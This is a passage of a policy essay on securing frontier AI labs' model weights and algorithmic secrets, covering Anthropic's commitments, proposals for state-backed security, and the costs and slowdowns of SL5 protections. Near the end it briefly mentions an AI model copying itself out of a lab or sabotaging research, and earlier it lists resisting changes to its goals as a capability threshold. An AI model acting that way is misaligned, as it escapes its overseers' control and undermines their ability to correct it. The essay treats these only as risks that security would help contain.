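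Nobody has measured the minimum security that AI companies would buy on their own. RAND doubts that a lab could reach SL5, the top level of its security scale, alone. This implies that companies' own efforts would fall short at the highest levels, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about those levels.

### What the labs have promised and done

The market does not seem to have failed completely, since Anthropic, at least, has promised substantial security measures. *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* (NBC DFW, 2025) describes a version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy under which it would add security protections before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. It would respond similarly to a model that could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher. An earlier version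 committed the company to sweeping its offices for hidden devices, which looks more sensible now that the recorder has been found at OpenAI.

But a company can rewrite its own promises. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had covered safeguards against theft as well as misuse, so weak security no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, which is good evidence that competition weakens security commitments.

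Anthropic's conduct since then has been better than the new text requires. In its October filing, it disclosed that it had delayed the start of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Companies list many possible risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone proves little. The delay is stronger evidence, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race so that it could better protect its weights.

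On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models act in line with human values and intentions). It is unclear whether this extends the delay in the filing or adds a second one. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

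In the same essay, Amodei called for rules that would block any company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. Such rules would appeal both to a company that worried about losing ground by acting alone and to a market leader that hoped to burden smaller competitors. Outsiders can't tell from the essay which motive matters more. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down substantially on its own.

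Anthropic is also an unusual company. Its founders keep 50.1 percent of the voting power after the listing, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Impatient shareholders therefore can't easily overrule a delay. A lab whose founders had less voting power might have gone ahead with training.

The labs have also hired people who know how spies work. The employment-data firm Revelio Labs called counterintelligence hiring a new phenomenon at frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Anthropic hired 9 people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, according to Revelio figures compiled by Reuters and reported in Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026). OpenAI appointed former NSA director Paul Nakasone to its board in 2024 and made Aristedes Mahairas, who had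 spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security in August 2025.

The labs have also changed their buildings. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times report, described turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. These measures help protect against threats from insiders and visitors but would do much less against a remote attack.

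Former officials bring skills and contacts but not their old agencies' powers, so hiring them doesn't lower the floor by much and might even raise it. Most of the new jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, well above government salaries, and demand for experienced people exceeds supply. A lab that hires a serving counterintelligence officer improves its own defenses but takes someone away from the agencies that are supposed to protect every lab.

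Labs do not appear to publish their security budgets, so outsiders have to estimate them from partial information. If all 56 of Anthropic's counterintelligence hires had stayed and earned $500,000 each, their salaries would come to $28 million a year. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and half a year of those salaries would be less than 0.2 percent of that. This estimate leaves out security engineers, guards, hardware and the cost of delays, which probably make up most of the total. Neither the estimate nor the growth in hiring shows whether Anthropic spends enough on security.

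Anthropic could afford to spend much more on security. Thezvi noted that it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its listing in November raised another $81 billion. The $2.30 billion in the invented example would have been less than 2 percent of the June figure. For a lab in this position, experienced people and time are much scarcer than money.

### How much the labs themselves stand to lose

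The best reply to the market-failure argument is that labs now have so much to lose that they will pay for good security without being told to. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times what it was in the same period of 2025.

The model partly supports this. If the firm's own loss rises from $10 billion to $100 billion and the loss to others stays at $90 billion, the firm will spend $2.30 billion, only about $0.32 billion less than society would want. In general, the gap in spending is

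½ ln(1 + E/L),

so it depends on the ratio between the two losses, not on how large L is by itself. If the loss to others also rises tenfold, to $900 billion, the gap goes back to $1.15 billion. This could easily happen, because the abilities that make a model worth more to customers also make it more useful to a foreign military.

L is also much smaller than the company's value. After a theft, the lab still has its weights, staff, customers and data centers. The lab would lose sales if the thief offered a cheap copy, but an intelligence service that kept the model for its own hackers would take no customers. The theft would damage the lab's reputation only if it became public, which is unlikely if a competent state service is responsible. TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice* reported that Amodei said in 2025 that some algorithmic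 secrets worth $100 million consisted of a few lines of code. Losing $100 million would hurt, but it would be a tiny fraction of the company's value.

The claim about harm to others therefore holds for a quiet theft by a state, which might harm the lab little and other people a great deal. It is weaker for criminals who would extort the lab or sell its model openly, because the lab would also suffer badly. The risk to the lab itself is probably enough to justify the SL3 measures. It is less likely to justify SL5, which costs far more and mainly protects against the attackers with the most reason to keep a theft secret.

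The claim about rivals also holds, though Anthropic's delays show that it is easy to exaggerate. A larger business gives a lab more to protect, but also more to lose by falling behind. In the model, if each dollar spent on security also loses the firm d dollars of business, the remaining risk is 0.5(1 + d)/L, so the risk stays the same if 1 + d and L both double. Anthropic has shown that a leading lab will give up several weeks for security, but no lab has yet shown that it would give up a year while its rivals kept training.

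Having a lot to lose doesn't do much to make labs share what they know about attacks, and a stock market listing adds investors who might react badly if a lab does share. But listed companies in the US must disclose material cyber incidents. Maryland Smith Research counted such rules among the new demands on corporate security budgets. The rules may reveal some break-ins but little about failed attempts, which other labs would also like to know about.

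A lab can't buy some defenses, however much it has at stake. Even a trillion-dollar company can't get a wiretap order or read the NSA's intercepts, so this is the strongest of the four claims. It supports a government role more directly than it supports contractor rules, because an agency can warn a lab about a suspicious recruit without having the right to inspect its servers.

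## Who has proposed state-backed security, and what would it require?

Nearly everyone who has written a proposal since 2023 accepts that if labs can't buy every defense they need, the government has to supply some of them. They disagree about how much the government should require of labs in return. The proposals range from a voluntary security handbook to something close to a government project.

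### A government project

Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case for state-backed security, the strongest option. Aschenbrenner thought labs might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, by about 2027. He argued that China's intelligence services would make AGI their top target once they understood its importance, and that no company could hold them off. In his view, only the government can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks, and draw on what the NSA knows about state attackers.

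Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought that getting the risk down to single digits would take, "more or less, a government project". This is one person's estimate, although RAND also thinks labs probably can't reach SL5 alone. Aschenbrenner also lists past operations by state hackers, including the theft of 22 million security-clearance files. Those files belonged to the US government, so the example also shows that government custody doesn't guarantee security. He concedes that the government's record is imperfect.

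His requirements go well beyond what most defense contractors face:

- Data centers have no connection to outside networks and are as hard to enter as a secure military base. This applies to the computers that serve a model to users as well as those that train it.
- Researchers work in SCIFs, which are secure rooms for handling classified intelligence.
- Staff hold clearances, take integrity tests, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.
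- Several people must approve before anyone runs code.
- The NSA or a similar agency keeps trying to break in.

He thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, so putting every researcher in a SCIF goes further than the problem he describes requires.

Aschenbrenner argues that labs need the government's help to withstand an all-out effort by a state to steal their secrets. Without it, he thinks they could still protect themselves against ordinary industrial espionage about as well as quantitative trading firms do, even though an employee at one of those firms could give away its secrets in an hour's conversation.

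He predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders still can't tell whether he was right. Chinese models have improved, and a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded that they were no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But the report attributes much of this progress to capabilities extracted from American models, mainly by harvesting their answers, which putting researchers in secure rooms would not prevent.

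Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that strict security would slow American labs too much. He argues that it is better for the country to keep a lead that grows at 90 percent of the current speed than to have China steal everything. The comparison depends on how much China would otherwise steal. Suppose rivals obtain a share a of a lab's progress if it does nothing and a share b if it takes strict measures, which slow its work by a fraction c. The lab then keeps

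1 − a

of its normal progress to itself without the measures, and

(1 − c)(1 − b)

with them. Aschenbrenner assumes a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.1, so security wins by 0.9 to 0. If rivals would obtain only 30 percent of the lab's progress without the measures and 20 percent with them, security wins by just 0.72 to 0.70. If the measures slow the lab by 15 percent instead of 10, it loses, by 0.68 to 0.70. The argument is very strong if theft is nearly total and weak if theft is modest, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies has good evidence about which is true. (The calculation also leaves out the harm a single stolen model could do.)

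### Licenses and state secrets

Gladstone AI, a consultancy, proposed a licensing system in an early 2024 action plan commissioned by the State Department. A new federal agency would decide who could train and release models above set thresholds of computing power. Gladstone also urged Congress to consider making it illegal to publish the weights of powerful models. It was concerned about misuse of AI and the loss of human control over it, as well as espionage.

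In April 2025 Gladstone published a second report, which focused more directly on lab security. According to *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), it described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, Chinese-made parts that could give hackers a way in, and a way to infer a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption. The data center attacks are sabotage, which most proposals for protecting weights barely address. The power-consumption attack is less alarming than it sounds, because it recovers a small model's design, not a large model's weights. Gladstone also thought that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including weights, though no public case confirms this.

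Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about the harms of excessive government secrecy, nonetheless wants more secrecy for AI. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. For intermediate ones, he would require safety evaluations, transparency, and state-enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights. For high-risk models, he proposes government-audited data centers, federal vetting and clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

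The new classification system would be the biggest legal change, because it would have to reach information that the government neither owns nor paid for. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent, since it restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private person came up with it. But the government applied that rule when it controlled nearly all nuclear work, whereas the labs already have hundreds of millions of customers.

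The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The paper also recommends tighter security for weights, but mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. It predicts that China and the United States will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain decisive superiority through AI. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers.

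Such a threat works only if each country can see what the other is building and is able to disrupt it. On that logic, perfect security at an American lab would have a drawback, because China could no longer trust its ability to stop a dangerous project and might strike early. Aschenbrenner wants to shut Chinese intelligence out completely, but the strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang gives a reason to stop well short of that, at least in defending against sabotage and spying by major powers.

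### Lessons from other dangerous industries

The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues is the most useful of these works for anyone who has to write rules. It looks at how the government already gets private companies to take security seriously, covering nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and contractors that handle classified or sensitive defense information. (The number of regimes is given as seven in the text, but the list has eight.) The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked at AI labs, and some officials were reluctant to take part because a new administration had just taken office.

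The regimes use three kinds of pressure. Some impose direct penalties. A health care provider that willfully exposes patient records can be fined, and the people responsible can go to prison. Others withdraw a privilege, such as a nuclear plant's license or a contractor's clearance. Regulators also use embarrassment. The health department keeps a public list, which the industry calls the "wall of shame", of breaches that affect more than 500 people.

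Officials seldom use the harshest penalties. They usually give a company a deadline to fix the problem and reserve punishment for serious or repeated violations. But the threat of punishment is less credible if the company can give up the regulated work. A power company can't run a reactor without a license, but a contractor can stop doing classified work if the rules become too burdensome. So the contractor model would give the government much less leverage over a lab than the nuclear model would.

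Mitch and colleagues' clearest evidence is about who checks compliance. For years the Defense Department let contractors certify that they followed its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors examined a sample and found that contractors lacked basic protections, including multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Auditors also found widespread noncompliance among health care organizations after years of self-assessment. So a law that let labs assess their own compliance would probably achieve little, even if its standards were excellent.

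Outside checks can fail too. Some of the scanners used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious problems received certificates. The number of staff investigating health-data breaches fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, at one point leaving 60 investigators to cover more than a million organizations. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and the program's legal authority expired in 2023. Staffing would be easier for a frontier AI regulator, which would have only a handful of companies to inspect, but its rules would go out of date much faster.

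The electric grid shows how a voluntary system can fail when its standards cannot be enforced. After a 1965 blackout affected more than 30 million people, the industry created its own reliability body. Some companies did not follow its standards, and the body itself asked for legal powers. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

This evidence is more about compliance than security. Mitch and colleagues could not find enough public data to say which regime protects companies best. It is also unclear how much anyone can learn about stopping a foreign intelligence service from a system designed for hospitals or payment processors.

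### What RAND's options would mean for a lab

RAND sets out four possible regimes without choosing among them. It says the choice should depend on how dangerous AI is and how far market incentives can deal with the danger.

The most binding proposal would need a new law. That law would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements, into a regulator overseen by a five-member board. Developers would have to register their models and report how many operations (individual steps of arithmetic) they used to train them. The heaviest duties would apply above 10²⁶ operations, where labs would have to submit a security plan, admit inspectors, let government hackers test their defenses, and report significant incidents within 72 hours. Employees of these labs could report violations confidentially.

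RAND suggests fines of $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, such as late reports, and up to $10 million for repeated failures to install core protections. A systemic failure would cost at least $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the lab fixed it. RAND would cap the total, for instance at 2 percent of annual revenue, or about one week's revenue. At its revenue pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would reach that cap after around four months of daily fines. A company in a close race might pay the fines and carry on, so the regulator's power to halt training or deployment would be a much stronger deterrent.

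Even this option calls for only roughly SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale. The second option applies to labs that sell to federal agencies. A lab whose model handled Secret or Top Secret material would need the equivalent of SL5, while one whose model handled ordinary personnel data would need no more than SL3. The General Services Administration, the government's procurement agency, would run the program and could withdraw a lab's authorization.

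This procurement option would also examine how a lab protects its model during development. Agencies can already use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services, but that approval does not subject the labs' own development systems to the full set of controls. However, a lab could avoid the option's top tier by declining the most sensitive work, and RAND warns that strict requirements might drive developers away. RAND therefore rates the mandatory option as more secure across the industry, even though the procurement option sets a higher standard.

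Under the third option, an industry consortium would write the standards and certify labs that chose to join. It could expel or publicly name members that broke the rules. RAND expects engineers who understand the systems to participate more willingly under this option, but it also expects weaker standards, because a lab that dislikes them can leave. The fourth option relies on voluntary cooperation with the government.

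### Rules that tighten as models improve

Several authors propose security duties that grow over time, because a fixed standard would be either too weak for future models or needlessly strict for current ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start by requiring companies to tell the government about large training runs and how they protect them. As models became riskier, the government would turn this reporting requirement into binding security standards. It might also require risk assessments and eventually its own approval before training began. Belfield says labs might need help from intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5.

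Belfield would enforce oversight by preventing companies that refuse it from accumulating the huge numbers of advanced chips they need. This is probably a stronger threat than RAND's fines, and it would work on a lab that had no government contracts. Auditors could check for secret training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be running undeclared work. In the final stage of his plan, the United States and its allies would combine the largest training runs in a joint public-private project at heavily secured sites.

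Belfield bases his scheme on the amount of computation used to train a model because developers know it in advance. They often learn what a model can do only after training it, when a spy may already have copied the weights. The scheme's first stage built on reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so this stage would now need a new legal basis.

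Computing power is a poor guide to danger, however, if methods keep improving. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, then in a little over two years a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take too few to fall in RAND's highest tier. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems, which would exclude older but still dangerous capabilities even sooner. A computation threshold could also miss a small lab whose main asset is an unpublished method.

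Arnold would set thresholds by what models can do, such as plan strategically, act autonomously or resist changes to their goals. Anthropic's Amodei also favors capability thresholds. These are closer to what policymakers care about, but a lab would need to secure a model before it finished testing it. The sensible compromise is to use the amount of computation to decide which training runs need protection at the start, then adjust the requirements based on test results. This would still not cover algorithmic secrets, which can be valuable before any training run begins.

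### What the labs say they want

The labs have mostly asked for government help without the full set of duties that defense contractors have. In its March 2025 submission to the White House's consultation on AI policy, Anthropic asked for channels to share threat intelligence with the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for people in the industry, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. In its own submission, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and protection from state laws it considered burdensome.

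Amodei also proposed a legal duty for labs to disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it doesn't stop spies. Anthropic has since moved toward stronger rules with Amodei's capability thresholds, though it would still have a lot of influence over where those thresholds were set.

Meta has an additional interest because it publishes the weights of some models for anyone to download. In July 2026 it signed an open letter with Nvidia, Palantir and others against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories feared that restrictions would weaken competition and push users toward Chinese systems. OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity'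 and 'accelerate innovation', Nvidia says*.

The letter conflicts with Arnold's proposal to treat high-risk models as state secrets and with Gladstone's possible ban on publishing weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't keep them secret, though it still has unpublished methods. The letter is not an argument against lab security in general, since a company can support open models and still want to protect its unreleased ones.

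Critics of state involvement also argue that companies already have strong reasons to protect their property, that compliance costs favor large firms, and that Chinese labs would not bear those costs. Mitch and colleagues take these objections seriously, noting that small businesses have stayed out of defense work because they could not afford to comply with the security rules. Some critics also doubt the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of catastrophe from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. But someone who agrees with him could still want to stop China from stealing commercially valuable technology.

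### Washington's position

The White House has preferred voluntary cooperation to mandates. The June memorandum, NSPM-11, directs agencies to help protect advanced AI, but DiMolfetta reported in July that the administration had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it had in its orders on quantum technology. On September 29, Trump said technology executives had agreed to voluntary standards. He has repeatedly played down calls for tighter control, citing the need to stay ahead of China.

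In Congress, the bipartisan Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a handbook on vulnerabilities, threat detection and defenses for highly sensitive AI systems. Arnold calls this modest proposal a "critical first step". The experts who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July also concentrated on what the government itself should do. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. More counterintelligence officers would help labs without imposing any duties on them.

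Other members of Congress are still trying to find out how secure the labs are. Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*. They asked how each company detects Chinese espionage, manages insider risks, protects sensitive information about its models, and alerts the government to threats.

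On September 30, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent a narrower request to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access model weights, and for details of the defenses against such attempts. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead by stealing one advanced model, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. The companies did not immediately comment.

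Khanna's request addresses the biggest gap in the public evidence, but even honest answers could mislead. A lab that monitors its systems closely might report hundreds of attempts, while one that monitors poorly might report none. Congress would need to know what each lab can detect before comparing the numbers. As a member of the minority party, Khanna also can't force the companies to answer.

### Compulsion, trigger and agency

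The main proposals differ on all three, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What it would require | Who would enforce it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness, 2024 | Labs approaching AGI | Isolated data centers, secure rooms, clearances, NSA testing | The government, through something close to its own project | Companies can't stop a top-priority state operation |
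| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Developers above computing thresholds | Licenses to train and release models | A new federal agency | Misuse, theft and loss of control |
| Arnold, 2025 | Developers of high-risk models, judged by capability | State-secret status, clearances, audited data centers | Not settled | Rival intelligence services already target labs |
| Mitch and colleagues, mandatory option, 2025 | Developers, with the heaviest duties above 10²⁶ operations | Protection at about SL3 to SL4, inspections, government testing | A stronger CAISI | A theft could harm the public more than the lab |
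| Belfield, 2024 | Companies planning frontier training runs | Reports first, then security standards and approvals | National regulators that control access to chips | Governments need assurance that no run is insecure or secret |
| Mitch and colleagues, federal-use option, 2025 | Labs whose models federal agencies use | Up to SL5, depending on the data | General Services Administration | Federal agencies need models they can trust |
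| Mitch and colleagues, industry option, 2025 | Labs that join | Shared standards and outside audits | An industry consortium | Labs may cut corners if they expect rivals to |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, 2025 | No lab has a duty | An NSA security handbook | Nobody | Labs need guidance on state threats |

Nevo's plan for SL5, published by the Institute for Progress, focuses on more specific forms of government support, as does the report by Americans for Responsible Innovation on critical-infrastructure status.

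Each of these proposals differs from the existing rules for defense contractors. Aschenbrenner and Arnold would extend the clearances and secure facilities in those rules to commercial technology that the rules don't cover. RAND's federal-use option would, like the contractor rules, tie security requirements to government business. Its mandatory option is closer to nuclear regulation, because the requirements would apply whether or not a lab sold anything to the government. In this debate, "like a defense contractor" usually describes how strict the security would be rather than the legal mechanism.

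Most authors agree that labs need some government help against the strongest state attackers. How far they would have the government compel labs depends largely on what they expect AI to become. Aschenbrenner thinks AI will decide military competition between states, so he accepts restrictions that would be absurd for an ordinary software company. Someone who expects steady commercial progress has little reason to accept them. RAND's staged approach is easier to defend while it is unclear which forecast is right, provided the government can tighten the rules quickly. But the physical changes needed for SL5 take years, so a government that waited for a dangerous model before ordering them would be too late.

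The choice of agency gets less attention than it deserves. The NSA knows the most about state hackers, the FBI investigates spies inside the country, and CAISI has experience testing models, but no one agency has all the expertise and legal authority a mandatory regime would need. RAND's plan would make CAISI the regulator, with the power to inspect the labs and stop them from training their most valuable models. But in an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had no permanent director and cited reports that the White House had abruptly removed two of its leaders.

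## What would defense-grade security cost in money and speed?

To reach SL5, a lab would need new buildings and chips, and its researchers would have to change how they work, so an agency's order alone would not be enough. Nevo wrote in August 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a capable state. Fairly detailed plans for SL5 now exist, but there is very little information about its cost, and nobody seems to have measured how much it would slow research.

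### A researcher's day

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives the most detailed description of work at SL5. It covers training, research and the lab's internal use of its models, all on a network with no outside connection. To use that network, a researcher would go to a "Red Zone", a shielded space that follows the government's specifications for handling classified intelligence. She would enter through a small chamber between two interlocking doors and leave her phone outside, because the draft bans wireless devices. The space would usually have no windows, and she would have to leave it to look something up on the internet.

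Inside this network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", where all training, fine-tuning, running of the model and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) take place. Nobody may program interactively in an enclave, and all code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs. If, for illustration, this took four hours, a researcher who normally makes twenty quick attempts at a problem in a day would get two. She could submit several attempts at once, but the result of one often determines what to try next.

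Outside the enclaves, people and AI models may run code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to run many of a lab's experiments this way. That should spare researchers a lot of waiting.

Software and data from outside would first go to a staging area physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Automated tools would screen everything, and people would review what the tools flagged. Installing an open-source package might take hours or days, instead of the minute it takes at most companies. According to the draft, even the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the lab would work more slowly and still not be fully protected.

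Sensitive operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian with the strictest vetting. The draft also says that only people vetted to that level may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Since every terminal on the network is in a Red Zone, a lab that followed this rule literally would have to vet all its researchers as custodians or have a custodian accompany them all day. This looks like a flaw in a first draft, because other passages reserve the strictest vetting for people who look after the weights.

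SL4 would be less drastic for people working with weights. They would still use restricted interfaces, but the network would not have to be fully isolated. Protecting algorithmic secrets at level 4 would be more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to reshape how a lab operates, with separate shielded workspaces and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The central principle is compartmentalization, so that as few people as possible know the whole of a method. A researcher might then spend weeks on a problem that a colleague has already solved.

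### Which measures cost money and which cost time

Many of the physical measures mainly cost money. The draft requires shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, so that outsiders can't pick up information from the equipment. It also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, in case one has a flaw. Guards and vetting staff are a continuing expense. None of this slows researchers much once it is in place.

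Vetted hardware takes a long time to obtain, but a lab could press its suppliers for better chips now and continue its research as usual until they arrive. SL5 requires AI chips that can keep the weights secret even from the host computer, and chip designers have to include that feature years before the chips go on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host's processor for this protection, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and commercial chipmakers don't design against physical attacks.

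Code approval, software screening and compartmentalization slow research every day they are in force. Hiring more reviewers helps a little, but spending more money can't restore the conversations that compartmentalization prevents.

Training across several data centers is a harder problem. The draft confines each weight enclave to one facility and caps the data that can leave it. Anything over the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. But sites training a model together must keep exchanging updates, and a full update can be as large as the model. At 400 kilobytes an hour, the cap in RAND's example, sending one terabyte would take about 285 years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of drives a day, but they admit that training across sites may prove infeasible. If so, a lab would need a single site with enough space and power for its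 biggest training run.

### The published estimates

Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national effort that the White House would coordinate. It would pay for research into secure chips and software, develop screening for lab staff, and have the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command stage realistic attacks every quarter. For the data centers, he proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and finally full-scale SL5 facilities. The government would own these and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

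Nevo says the full-scale facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". He doesn't break the figure down, so the extra cost of security could be a small part of it or most of it. A large AI data center can cost tens of billions of dollars without any special protection, and a lab that moved its work to an SL5 site would need less computing power elsewhere.

Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. In an earlier estimate, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said his estimate wasn't well calibrated. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If that were two-thirds of its budget for those six months and SL5 took the other third, SL5 would cost about $9 billion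 a year. Anthropic also has other expenses, so a third of its total budget would be more.

| Source | Figure | What it refers to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, 2024 | A third of a company's budget | Reaching SL5 | A personal guess |
| Ladish, citing RAND, 2024 | Up to five years | Research needed for SL5 | RAND's judgment |
| Thiergart, 2025 | One to two years | When SL5 needs to be ready | Her expectations of AI progress |
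| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years | A government-led sprint | A proposal |
| Nevo, 2025 | Tens of billions of dollars | Full-scale SL5 facilities | No breakdown |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | When labs should have the option of SL5 | A target |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Six months | Time to switch SL5 on | A target |

Most of the dates are targets. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that SL5 had to happen within one to two years. She based this on how soon she expected human-level AI, not on how long construction would take. In the same talk, she put most frontier labs between SL2 and SL3, which was also an informal estimate.

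Sources differ on the target switch-on time. *Lisa Thiergart*, a staff profile from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), gives it as one to three months rather than six. IST thinks that, on the present path, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone achieves SL5.

Nevo and Thiergart both want labs to have the option of SL5 without having to use it immediately. Nevo argues that creating this option does not slow AI progress. This is mostly true of government research and pilot sites, although labs would have to spare some of their best security engineers. But progress would slow once a lab started using SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect a lab to need SL5 as it approaches fully automated AI research, when a delay of even a week would hurt it most.

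Better evidence may come from mock SL5 data centers that Thiergart's organization is building in coordination with frontier labs, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. If two similar teams did the same tasks, one in a mock center and one in an ordinary office, the labs could measure the slowdown directly instead of relying on another expert estimate.

### Would safety research slow down too?

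Some people who want labs to be careful worry that strict security would slow safety research at least as much as it slows work on making models more capable. In a lot of safety research, people probe the strongest available model to see how it misbehaves, so many of them need flexible access to it. Interpretability researchers also need to see inside the model, so under the draft standard they would work in the enclaves, where the rules are strictest. They often want to export large amounts of data on the model's internal activity, which could exceed the data cap or reveal something about the weights. Outside testers and academics might lose access altogether.

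Capabilities research would suffer as well, since training and fine-tuning also take place in the enclaves. What matters is which slows down more. If safety work would take place at its normal rate for the T months that a lab needs to build its next model, and security slows capabilities research by a fraction c and safety research by a fraction g, then the lab finishes the model with

T(1 − g)/(1 − c)

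months' worth of safety work. Suppose T = 12, c = 0.1 and g = 0.2. The lab finishes the model after 13.3 months but has done only 10.7 months' worth of safety work on the way. It arrives later and less prepared. If both kinds of research slow by the same fraction, it has done the full 12 months' worth and the rest of society has had more time to get ready.

So a lab that adopts SL5 should be careful about how it affects g. It could give safety teams priority in the approval queue, or approve a set of interpretability tools in advance so researchers could reuse them without waiting.

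Weak security can also harm safety. Ladish's research group had the weights of Meta's Llama 2, so they could remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars. A thief could do the same to a stolen model, and would have little reason to follow the lab's other precautions. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that many defenses against spies would help contain an AI model that tried to copy itself out of the lab or sabotage the lab's research. A safety researcher who objects to SL5 because it slows experiments has to weigh that delay against the chance that someone careless gets the model.

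### Brundage's case for protecting only the weights

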